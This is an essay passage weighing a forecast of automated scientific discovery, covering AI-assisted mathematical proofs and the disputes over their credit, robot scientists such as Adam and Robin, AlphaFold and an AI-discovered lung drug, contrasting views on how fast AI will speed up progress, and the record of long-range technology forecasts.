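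Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such an algorithm on 23 November 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their account in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they had verified, simplified and clarified the result themselves. The practical gain is again small, because the best earlier method without random choices was slower by a factor of less than about five on any network anyone could build.

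This is unusually good evidence of a machine's contribution because the three researchers do not sell the model and could have improved their own reputations by saying less about it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function turns one complex number, s, into another. When the real part of s is greater than 1, its value is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...

Mathematicians have a standard way to extend ζ(s) to other values of s. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every s for which ζ(s) = 0 has a real part of 1/2. The zeros carry information about the primes because the sum above also equals a product with one factor for each prime. If Riemann was right, the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x.

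Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which also covers a generalised version on which many other theorems depend. In IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Hector Pasten says that a proof that people understood would be "something like a Rosetta Stone" for connecting branches of mathematics. According to the article, the proof has no immediate practical applications.

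Alpöge contributed more than the people in most of the other cases. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he worked with Claude for about six weeks, directing the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives one idea he credits to Claude, the length to use for a chain of "theta lifts", a technique from the theory of automorphic forms. He admitted that he had not mastered all the mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His employer sells Claude, so he has a reason to be generous to it, but he also gave up a good deal of personal credit.

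The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. Within a day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. They had confirmed four things:

1. The Lean statement of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found on their own machines.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement, and not a similar but easier one.
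4. Several independently written checkers accept the proof.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already described a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit this proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer.

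Mathematicians will need much longer to understand the proof. They have made some progress, since a version of only 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein also confirmed this version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for a solution, but will consider awarding it only once at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept the proof.

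### Who did what

| Result | Who chose the problem? | Who produced the idea? | Who saw that it mattered? | Who confirmed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | Erdős posed it; OpenAI included it in a test | OpenAI's model | Mathematicians, long before | Outside mathematicians |
| Local smoothing | Sogge posed it | OpenAI's model | Mathematicians, long before | Lean |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Impagliazzo and Paturi posed it | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, separately | Computer scientists, long before | Lean, then people with simpler proofs |
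| Minimum spanning trees | Computer scientists posed it | GPT-6.2 Astra | Computer scientists, long before | Khanna, Putterman and Song |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann posed it; Alpöge took it up | Claude, with Alpöge steering | Mathematicians, long before | Several checkers, run by many people |

In every case a machine produced most or all of the idea, but people had chosen the problem and already knew that a solution would matter. By contrast, the agent that noticed the repeats in viral DNA had to judge for itself whether they were worth reporting. The models in this section had to judge which approaches to pursue, which takes considerable mathematical taste, but nobody had to rely on that judgement because a bad choice produced no proof.

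### Complaints about credit

The sharpest dispute concerned the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September 2026. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had posted hours earlier about progress he and Alpöge had made, building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started.

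Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it had learned about from their work. OpenAI says its researchers heard rumours that two of the Clay Institute's prize problems had been solved, and on 1 September they set a new model to work on the others. About 10,000 agents took part, at a cost of millions of dollars. A Lean proof establishes that a theorem is true but does not record where the approach came from, so it cannot settle this dispute.

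Mathematicians also object that OpenAI's papers leave out earlier work. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* points to a passage that closely resembles one in a ten-year-old paper that OpenAI did not cite. The older paper's author believes the model learned from it. The resemblance does not prove that the model copied the passage, but a human author would have had to cite the older paper.

OpenAI has replied that it will not seek academic credit for its models' discoveries. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that, for the October results, OpenAI asked groups of outside experts to write explanations, which will be credited to them, and to make sure that earlier researchers are credited too. This meets part of the complaint but leaves other people to find the missing citations. According to Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Sztuczna inteligencja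 dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?*, the experts are unpaid, though OpenAI gave the Simons Foundation $5 million for workshops and conferences on AI's results. An advisory panel that OpenAI set up recommended that companies not choose particular people for early access, because this is unfair to everyone else.

Others complain that the papers are nearly unreadable. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen found that one of them explained routine preparation at length but introduced the crucial step deep in the paper, as if it were obvious. Yuen wrote that the Lean proof gave him no understanding. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the paper published with it. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the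 problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

### Companions, breakthroughs and experiments

Horvitz's phrase "companions in discovery" describes Alpöge's six weeks with Claude well, and also how Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT. It understates the machine's role in the work on minimum spanning trees, where people mostly checked and tidied up. Horvitz also expected machines to form theories, but there is less evidence of that, because the proofs contain new methods but all answer questions that people had asked.

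His forecast of breakthroughs requires people to credit automated scientists with advances, and some experts with no commercial interest now do. The Lean and Mathlib communities, however, congratulated Alpöge on the Riemann proof without mentioning Claude. These results are certainly breakthroughs in mathematics, but calling them world-changing would be an exaggeration because the ETH algorithm is useless on any computer and the Riemann hypothesis has no immediate application.

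Success in mathematics also does not guarantee success in experimental sciences. If each of Claude's 650 failed ideas had needed a month in a laboratory, testing them one after another would have taken 54 years. Lean identifies which line of a proof is wrong, whereas a failed experiment may mean a bad idea or a contaminated sample. Companies can train models on huge numbers of mathematical problems and automatically reward every valid proof, but they cannot do the same with clinical trials.

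A proof also covers every case of its theorem, not just the samples tested in an experiment, but it cannot establish that its assumptions describe nature. OpenAI's third announcement on 26 October was of an unreleased 1,147-page proof that the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics is sound. Hindustan Times points out that many physicists had taken this for granted because the theory's predictions already matched their measurements.

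## Machine discoveries in the laboratory and the test of a world-changing result

A laboratory result takes longer to establish than a proof that Lean can check. Robot scientists have done part of this work since the 2000s, but their findings so far matter mainly to specialists.

### How Adam found its genes

Ross King's group built the robot scientist Adam at Aberystwyth University in Wales, as the successor to the machine it had described in 2004. Adam worked on a gap in the knowledge of baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast must make certain enzymes, because they had seen the reactions these enzymes drive, but they did not know which genes carried the instructions for them. Adam looked for the genes in a closed loop, in which the result of each experiment affects the choice of the next:

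1. Its software looked up genes that make the missing enzyme in other species. If a yeast gene resembled one of them, the software hypothesised that the yeast gene does the same job.
2. It chose a yeast strain that lacked this gene, and a chemical to add to the strain's food. If the hypothesis was right, the chemical should affect this strain's growth differently from that of ordinary yeast.
3. A robot took the strain from a freezer, grew it and measured the growth every half hour or so. It could start over a thousand such experiments a day, each lasting up to five days.
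4. The software compared the growth curves and calculated whether the difference was larger than chance would explain.
5. It kept, dropped or revised the hypothesis, and went back to the second step.

The choice of experiment matters most when time and chemicals are expensive. Suppose that exactly one of four genes makes the enzyme, and that the probabilities are 0.4 for gene A, 0.3 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D. An experiment has two possible results, poor growth and normal growth. If p is the probability of poor growth, the experiment is expected to yield this much information, in bits:

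information = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

| Yeast grows poorly if the gene is | p | Information | Cost | Information per £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.97 | £10 | 0.97 |
| A or D | 0.5 | 1.00 | £25 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.47 | £10 | 0.47 |

The experiment that splits the possibilities evenly gives the robot the most information, but the one that tests only gene A is nearly as informative and much cheaper. The numbers in this example are invented. King's 2004 machine used a related calculation. It reached a given accuracy at about a third of the cost of always running the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth of the cost of choosing experiments at random.

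King and colleagues reported Adam's results in *Science* in 2009. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes, and its experiments supported 12 that had no earlier evidence. For six of the others, the group later found good evidence in the literature that was not in Adam's database. These were rediscoveries, but they showed that the method worked. In one case Adam linked three genes to a single enzyme that helps yeast make lysine, a building block of proteins. Such an enzyme is hard to trace because the yeast can lose one of the genes with little effect. The researchers purified the three proteins and confirmed the result by hand.

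Adam's findings were new, correct and useful to yeast researchers. People had picked the subject and fixed the form of every hypothesis ("this gene makes that enzyme"), but Adam chose the specific hypotheses and tested them itself, which BACON and AM never did.

### Eve and the Chalmers system

King's next robot, Eve, searched for drugs. Ordinary screening tests every compound in a library. Eve tested some, built a statistical model of what the successful ones had in common, and used the model to choose which to test next. In 2015 King's group reported that a compound developed against cancer blocks an enzyme the malaria parasite needs. In 2018 it reported a similar result for triclosan, an ingredient of some toothpastes, but neither compound has become a malaria drug.

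Eve, the system King's group runs at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, now has language models. Wik (2026) describes the system in a September 2026 university announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*. The research paper behind it, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* by Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), describes a combination of old and new methods. Software searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns, then linked these patterns statistically to the levels of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) in thousands of mutant strains. This produced 1,933 hypotheses. Language models designed experiments for those the system ranked highest and turned the designs into instructions for the robots.

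One pattern was that caffeine-tolerant strains tend to contain little arginine, an amino acid. The system therefore predicted that extra arginine would make ordinary yeast more sensitive to caffeine, and it did. Caffeine alone cut growth by about half, and arginine alone had little effect, but the two together cut growth more than expected from their separate effects. Alanine, which the system used for comparison, made less difference.

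Of nine hypotheses, three correctly predicted how the added substance would change the yeast's resistance to a poison or other stress. Three predicted the wrong direction, and tests of the other three showed no clear effect. The system therefore did no better than chance at predicting the direction of the six clear effects, though six cases are too few to conclude much. Some of the wrong predictions still led to findings. For example, the system predicted that lysine would make yeast more vulnerable to very sugary surroundings, but lysine protected it.

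One of the three successes came from a second cycle of experiments. After an experiment on formic acid, the system looked for substances in the cells whose levels correlated with better growth, picked aminoadipate, and ordered a new test. Aminoadipate partly protected the yeast. Brunnsåker and colleagues believe nobody had shown this before, but note that formic acid and aminoadipate are each highly toxic on their own, which makes the size of the effect hard to interpret.

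People prepared the stock solutions, sometimes carried plates between machines, copied files between computers that were not on the same network, and checked the experiments for safety. They also defined what sort of hypothesis the system could form. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the system needed no other intellectual input from people. They concede that hand-written rules could have replaced the language models in some steps. King's claims are more reserved than the title of the announcement. Wik quotes him as saying that human scientists remain essential for setting priorities and for judging what a result means more broadly.

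*Genesis* (2024) describes a larger project by King's group, a robot scientist with a thousand tiny growth chambers that is meant eventually to run a thousand cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day. That would help in studying yeast, which grows in hours, but not anything that takes years to respond.

### Robin and the eye drug

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, automated the thinking and left the laboratory work to people. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of language-model agents that the researchers used to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age.

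Robin read 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms behind the disease. Its top-ranked idea was that a layer of cells at the back of the eye is failing to clear away waste, and it suggested testing whether drugs make such cells take in more of it. After reading about 400 more papers, it proposed 30 existing drugs. The researchers tested five. One, Y-27632, worked, and Robin proposed a follow-up experiment to see which genes it switches on. Robin then proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

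It is unclear how well ripasudil worked. Robin's analysis found that treated cells took in 7.5 times as much as untreated ones, while a human analysis found 1.75 times as much. Both found a benefit, but the difference would matter to someone deciding whether to pay for a trial. The cells were also in a dish, and they were taking in fluorescent beads rather than the waste Robin had suggested, because the laboratory had beads available.

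Robin's idea was close to what biologists already knew. A paper it read had shown that Y-27632 helps such cells, and ripasudil blocks the same enzyme. Clinical Laboratory International cites the commentator Olivier Elemento's observation that the successful ideas of Robin and of Google's similar system, Co-Scientist, largely recombine facts already in the literature. This is a fair description but a weak criticism. Ghareeb and colleagues give several cases in which the facts behind a new use for an old drug had been published for years before anyone connected them, 22 years in the case of ketamine. A machine that found such connections early would be very useful even if it never produced an original idea about biology.

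### A chemical reaction in a month

In October 2026, Google and the Polish company Molecule.one let AI models choose the research question as well. They connected Google's Gemini 4 Argon to Maria, Molecule.one's AI system for chemistry, which controls a robotic laboratory. The two groups published a preprint, *Near Autonomous Discovery of One-pot Carbon–Carbon Bond Formation*, which is listed in Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* summarises the work.

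According to TechCrunch, work began on 2 October, when the system received the kind of advice a professor gives a doctoral student. It was told that it might look at promising new reagents and that all the steps should take place in one vessel, which saves money. Three days later it produced a plan to join two common types of building block, then remove a single nitrogen atom so that two carbon atoms bonded directly. Many medicines contain the resulting arrangement.

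On 12 October, Maria planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and chemists adjusted them. The robots ran them two days later. Nearly all failed because the nitrogen did not move. Chemists tested the products and found that two ingredients used in almost every experiment were incompatible, which neither they nor the AI models had predicted. One experiment had worked, and it did not contain the troublesome ingredient.

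After some further work by hand, the chemists and the AI models planned 96 more experiments with a replacement. This time 37 succeeded. In a final run of seven reactions in a single vessel, six succeeded. By 1 November the method had worked on a wide range of starting materials. Inc. Russia reports that the team made 52 compounds, of which 39 had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues, and that one reagent costs less than a tenth as much as the specialised alternative.

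This is a real discovery, probably a useful one, and the AI models produced the idea. But chemists helped rescue it. Without their diagnosis, the models might have changed the temperature, the solvent and other conditions before changing the right ingredient. The system also misread some of the papers it cited. The preprint's phrase "near autonomous" is therefore about right, if readers take the word "near" seriously.

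An earlier project with OpenAI divided the work similarly. GPT-5.4 proposed improving a reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen and suggested using a mild oxidant. R&D World reports that chemists then repeated 14 representative reactions by hand. Yields rose in 11 and more than doubled in eight.

| | Who formed the hypothesis? | Who ran the experiments? | Who interpreted the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
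| Adam | Software | A robot | Software, with later checks by people |
| Chalmers system | Software | Robots, with people moving some plates | Software |
| Robin | AI models | People | AI models, with instructions from experts |
| Gemini and Maria | AI models, after broad advice | Robots, and chemists for some tests | AI models and chemists |

Researchers can easily neglect to confirm a result when a robot can start a new experiment instead. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) compares 28 automated research projects step by step, and it has a question mark under confirmation for four of the six chemistry projects.

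### What would count as world-changing

None of these results has changed the world, and most never will. Horvitz did not define "world-changing", but the term could reasonably mean having a large effect on people outside the result's own field. A cheap cure for malaria would qualify even if biologists found the science behind it dull, but a new fact about yeast that every yeast biologist uses would not.

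Such effects take time. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but factories began to make large amounts of penicillin only in the 1940s. Biologists showed in 2012 that they could use CRISPR to cut DNA at chosen places, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023. Anyone who judges a discovery in its first year can therefore judge only its prospects. The delay also brings Horvitz's deadline forward, because a discovery made in 2048 could hardly have changed the world by 2050.

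The strongest candidate so far is AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind that predicts the shape of a protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. Finding one shape in the laboratory could take a doctoral student years. AlphaFold learned from the roughly 170,000 shapes that biologists had worked out. It also compares related proteins from many species, because two places in the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. In a blind test in 2020, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind has since released predictions for over 200 million proteins.

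Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, and the other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins. By then, according to the Nobel committee, over two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold. It has had a large effect on biology, but its effect on everyone else is harder to find, since nobody can yet point to a widely used medicine that would not exist without it. Such a medicine may well come, since only six years have passed and penicillin took longer than that to go from discovery to wide use.

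AlphaFold would not meet Horvitz's forecast even then, because it is not an automated scientist. Biologists posed the folding problem decades ago, and DeepMind's researchers solved it by building the program. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape on request, but it does not choose which proteins to study, run tests or revise its conclusions. The comparison with Galileo's telescope fits it quite well. The Nobel committee was able to give the prize to two people without much argument over who deserved it.

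Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used its software to choose a protein to target and generate molecules that might block it. In a trial of 71 patients in China, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more on average after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The groups were small, with fewer than 20 patients each.

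In September 2026, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* announced the start of the final stage of testing for a drug to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company called it the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well. Success would matter a great deal to patients, because existing drugs slow the scarring but do not cure the disease. Whether one drug for one lung disease counts as a world-changing result is a matter of judgment, and most people would probably want more.

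Software did more here than the word "tool" suggests, because it proposed both the target and the molecule. But people chose the disease, selected from the software's suggestions, made the compounds and designed the trials. Insilico accurately describes rentosertib as discovered with AI, which stops short of crediting an automated scientist. AlphaFold has had the clearer effect so far, while software made more of the suggestions that led to rentosertib.

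### Amodei's argument for fast progress

Anthropic's Dario Amodei, a former biologist, thinks such cases will soon be ordinary. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) he predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He called this the "compressed 21st century". The clock starts when what he calls powerful AI exists. His reasoning has roughly these steps:

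1. AI will outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and run as millions of copies, each faster than a person.
2. Such an AI can do the whole of a biologist's job. It will invent methods and direct experiments, through robots or by telling people what to do, as well as analyse data.
3. A small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive much of the progress in biology. They are mostly new ways to measure or change living things, such as gene editing. A shortage of talented people limits how many there are, so AI could increase the rate tenfold or more.
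4. Experiments and trials will slow things down less than people expect, because AI can run many in parallel, replace some with simulations, and produce drugs that work so well that trials are quick.

Ten times the usual rate for five to ten years gives the 50 to 100 years.

The claim about ability looks much stronger than it did in 2024, since AI models have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), an essay mostly about dangers, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, though it might take much longer. There is less evidence that AI can do a biologist's whole job. Robin needed people to do the physical lab work, and Maria needed a chemist to find out what had gone wrong. Robin is already an old system, though, and better models will presumably need less help.

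As evidence that talent is in short supply, Amodei points out that biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took some 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Cleverer people might have seen this sooner, or they might still have had to wait, because the clues lay in the genomes of many bacteria and viruses, which took years to sequence. The repeats that Claude noticed in viral DNA are a small test. Amodei's case will look stronger if agents can find out what that system does and turn it into a tool within a year or two.

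His point about trials has some simple mathematics behind it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect, a trial needs about this many patients in each of two groups:

n ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the average benefit divided by how widely patients vary. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, and one that works twice as well needs only 100. Better drugs therefore make trials smaller, but however well a drug works, a trial has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. A trial of a drug that prevents Alzheimer's also cannot finish until the people on the placebo have had time to develop the disease, unless regulators accept an earlier sign of it, such as a blood test result, as a substitute.

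Amodei's favourite precedent is the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. Moderna's took eleven months from design to authorisation in 2020. But governments were paying, and infections were so common that the trials collected enough cases within months, neither of which is true of most diseases.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow progress

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then at Princeton, reached a very different conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). Like Horvitz, they compare AI with electricity, and also with the internet. Their essay is about AI in general, but the argument applies directly to medicine:

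1. Inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them are separate stages, and society feels the effects only at the end.
2. Some knowledge comes only from trying things out in the world. Where mistakes can kill people, society rightly limits how fast anyone may do so.
3. Organisations, laws and habits change slowly. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because they first had to rebuild their factories around them.
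4. If AI speeds up one stage, the others hold everything up.

It follows that even very fast progress in AI would change the world gradually.

Rentosertib's history fits this well. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from the search for a target to a chosen molecule, in early 2021. If regulators approve the drug in 2030, testing will have taken nine years, for a total of ten and a half. Speeding up a share f of a process by a factor s makes the whole process faster by

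overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

The discovery stage took 1.5 of the 10.5 years, so f is about 0.14. If AI had done that stage ten times as fast, the whole process would have gone only 1.15 times as fast. Even instant discovery would have made it only 1.17 times as fast.

This calculation is less damaging to Amodei than it looks, because it is about how long one drug takes, and he is mainly interested in how much progress happens. If AI produced ten times as many good drugs and all of them went into trials together, patients would wait nine years for the first and then get ten times as many each year. AI could also pick better drugs. The industry association BIO calculated that only about 8% of drugs that entered human trials between 2011 and 2020 would reach approval. If AI raised this to 40%, five times as many would get through with no change to the trials. Someone would still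 have to find the patients, doctors and money for all these trials, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the next delay there.

They extended their argument to research in *Could AI Slow Science?* (July 2025). They pointed out that scientists publish far more papers than they used to without making obviously faster progress, and suggested that AI could make this worse by speeding up production when the hard part is understanding. Mathematicians' complaints about proofs that nobody can read give this some support. Coley (2026), a chemical engineer at MIT, is more hopeful, arguing that scientists can do more than save time with these tools if they use them to ask better questions.

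Narayanan and Kapoor have also narrowed the dispute. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), written with forecasters who expect very rapid change, they agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do everything people can, arrived and went into use soon. Amodei lists slow experiments, scarce data and human rules among the limits on his prediction. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a very capable AI would find ways round those limits or be slowed by them as people are.

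### What would favour either side

Most of the evidence that could settle this will not exist before the 2030s, because a drug entering trials now would normally still be in them in 2030. Drugs approved in the next few years will mainly come from research done before powerful AI, whoever is right.

| Observation | Would favour Amodei | Would favour Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first human test to approval, outside emergencies (about ten years by BIO's count) | Falls to three or four years | Falls by a year or two |
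| Share of drugs entering trials that win approval | Rises to a third or more | Stays near one in ten |
| New drugs approved in the US each year, about 50 according to Ghareeb and colleagues | Reaches several hundred in the 2030s | Rises slowly while the number of candidates soars |
| New techniques as useful as gene editing | Several a year | Many reports and few that laboratories adopt |

The thresholds are rough, and neither side has agreed to them. The earliest sign should come from the share of drugs that pass mid-stage trials, where most fail because they do not work. If AI-designed drugs passed much more often than others, that would show AI is choosing better drugs, years before any were approved. Rentosertib has passed that stage, but a single drug is not enough to establish a pass rate.

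Horvitz's forecast can come true even if progress is slower than Amodei predicts. CRISPR took eleven years to go from a laboratory method to an approved treatment, without help from powerful AI. At that speed, something a machine discovers in the late 2030s could be treating patients by 2050. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there will be fewer such discoveries and they will spread more slowly, but Horvitz predicted only "several".

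## How much a date fifty years away is worth

Horvitz expected most of his forecast to come true by 2056 and the breakthroughs to come by mid-century, but he gave no reasons for either date. The magazine had chosen fifty years to match its anniversary. Evidence for a date that far away could come from the record of earlier forecasts, expert surveys, or a trend that leads to the date. All three kinds exist for translation and discovery by machine, though most of this evidence concerns much shorter periods.

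### Forecasts made between 1954 and 1988

In January 1954 a team from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that in five years, or perhaps three, machines might well be translating between several languages in important fields.

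In a 1957 lecture, published in 1958, Simon and Newell made four predictions for the next ten years. The blog Conversable Economist reprints them. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion, discover and prove an important theorem, and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) surveyed 82 experts for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, on subjects from medicine to space travel. The panel's median date for automated language translators was 1972.

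One way to compare such forecasts is to divide the wait that followed by the wait the forecaster expected:

ratio = years the event took ÷ years the forecaster allowed

| Forecast | Date given | Date met, on a generous reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown and IBM, 1954: useful translation between several languages | 1959 at the latest | 1997 | 43 ÷ 5 = 8.6 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | 40 ÷ 10 = 4.0 |
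| Simon and Newell, 1957: important new theorem | 1967 | 1996 | 39 ÷ 10 = 3.9 |
| RAND panel, 1964: automated language translators | 1972 | 1997 | 33 ÷ 8 = 4.1 |

For translation, 1997 is the year the search engine AltaVista launched Babel Fish, a free web service that gave rough translations between English and several other European languages. Under a stricter standard, machines would have to match ordinary professionals in some major languages, which they did by about 2025. Using that date raises Dostert's ratio to 71 ÷ 5, or 14, and the RAND panel's to 61 ÷ 8, or 7.6.

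The ratio for the theorem depends just as much on how the forecast is read. A generous judge could accept the program EQP's 1996 proof of Robbins's conjecture. But Simon and Newell wrote that a computer would "discover and prove" the theorem, and EQP only proved what Robbins had proposed. The refutation of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 fits their words better, because OpenAI's model found that the conjecture was false and then proved it. That was 69 years after the forecast, for a ratio of 6.9. Counting the four-colour theorem of 1976, for which a computer only checked cases, gives 1.9. The forecast was therefore nine, 29 or 59 years late, depending on what "important theorem" means.

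In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons. His description is fair if the aim was to name things that computers would one day do. But it greatly overstates his success with the dates, since chess had taken four times as long as he allowed and the other predictions were still open to dispute.

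In his 1988 address as president of the AAAI, Raj Reddy took the safer course of setting challenges for the field without dates. One was a computer that makes a major mathematical discovery, and another was a telephone that translates a conversation as people speak. Skype began public tests of such a translation service in December 2014, 26 years later, and the mathematical discovery took 38 years. Neither was late, because Reddy had not promised a date. His list was useful for choosing what to research, but not for deciding when to stop training interpreters.

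These cases make forecasters look worse than they were. People quote Simon and Newell because their predictions failed, while forecasts that came true on time get less attention. Reviews that start from a complete list are fairer. In 2002 Richard Albright had judges assess 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967 for the last third of the century. Fewer than half had arrived by 2000, but for computers and communications the figure was about 80%. That is a good result for forecasts of up to 33 years, although Kahn and Wiener had picked the innovations they thought most likely.

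Forecasts of human-level AI have a poorer reputation. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 of them in 2012 and found that experts gave much the same dates as amateurs. In over a third, the predicted date was 15 to 25 years away, whenever the forecast was made. This suggests that forecasters tend to choose a date close enough to be exciting but far enough away to be safe.

Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran one of the few long tests in which forecasters gave probabilities. They scored forecasts of world politics made in 1988 and 1997 over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than well-informed generalists on which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not on which borders would change. Expertise can therefore help at long range in some subjects, but it is hard to tell beforehand which. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence on long-range forecasting in 2019 and concluded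 that most old forecasts are too vague to score and almost none came with a probability. There is no good collection of scored fifty-year forecasts from which to estimate how reliable Horvitz's is.

### Delphi surveys

RAND's 1964 panel used a method called Delphi, which is meant to get more out of a group of experts than a committee meeting would:

1. Each expert answers alone and anonymously, so that nobody defers to the most senior person.
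2. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, such as the median and the range of the middle half.
3. The experts answer again, and may change their minds.
4. The organisers repeat this until the answers stop moving much.

Suppose five experts give 1970, 1974, 1980, 1995 and 2010 as the date for automatic translation. After seeing that the median is 1980, they answer 1974, 1976, 1980, 1985 and 1990 in the next round. The spread shrinks from 40 years to 16, though the experts may have learned nothing about translation between the rounds except what the others thought.

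Sackman (1974) made this complaint, among many others, in *Delphi Assessment*, a review that RAND itself published. He examined about 150 Delphi studies and called their agreement "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He also found that the questions were vague, that experts gave snap judgements on complicated matters, and that their answers were often indistinguishable from laypeople's. Hardly anyone checked the forecasts against what later happened. He recommended that governments and companies stop using the method until someone had validated it.

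Sackman admitted that he had not read all the studies and had suggested but not proved that most of their results were unreliable. He also did not systematically compare Delphi with other forecasting methods, so his review does not show that a lone expert or a committee would do better. His most relevant complaint here is that the questions were vague. "Automated language translators" could mean Babel Fish or a machine as good as a professional, and on the stricter reading the RAND panel's forecast was off by another 28 years.

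RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) lists automated translators among the survey's predictions that came true, but does not mention that the panel expected them to arrive in 1972. The panel also expected fusion power and a crewed landing on Mars, and no one has achieved either.

Firschein, Fischler and colleagues framed their questions more carefully in their 1973 Delphi survey, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*. They described hypothetical AI products and asked experts in the field to estimate when each would exist as a prototype and when it would be sold commercially. In translation, the Georgetown program was a prototype by 1954, but the public didn't have a free service until 43 years later, so an expert who was right about the prototype could still have been decades wrong about the commercial version.

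### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest modern surveys, writing to people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others, chosen at random, the same question about every occupation. The table gives the years by which the combined answers imply a 50% chance of each.

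| Survey | Replies | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21% of those invited) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
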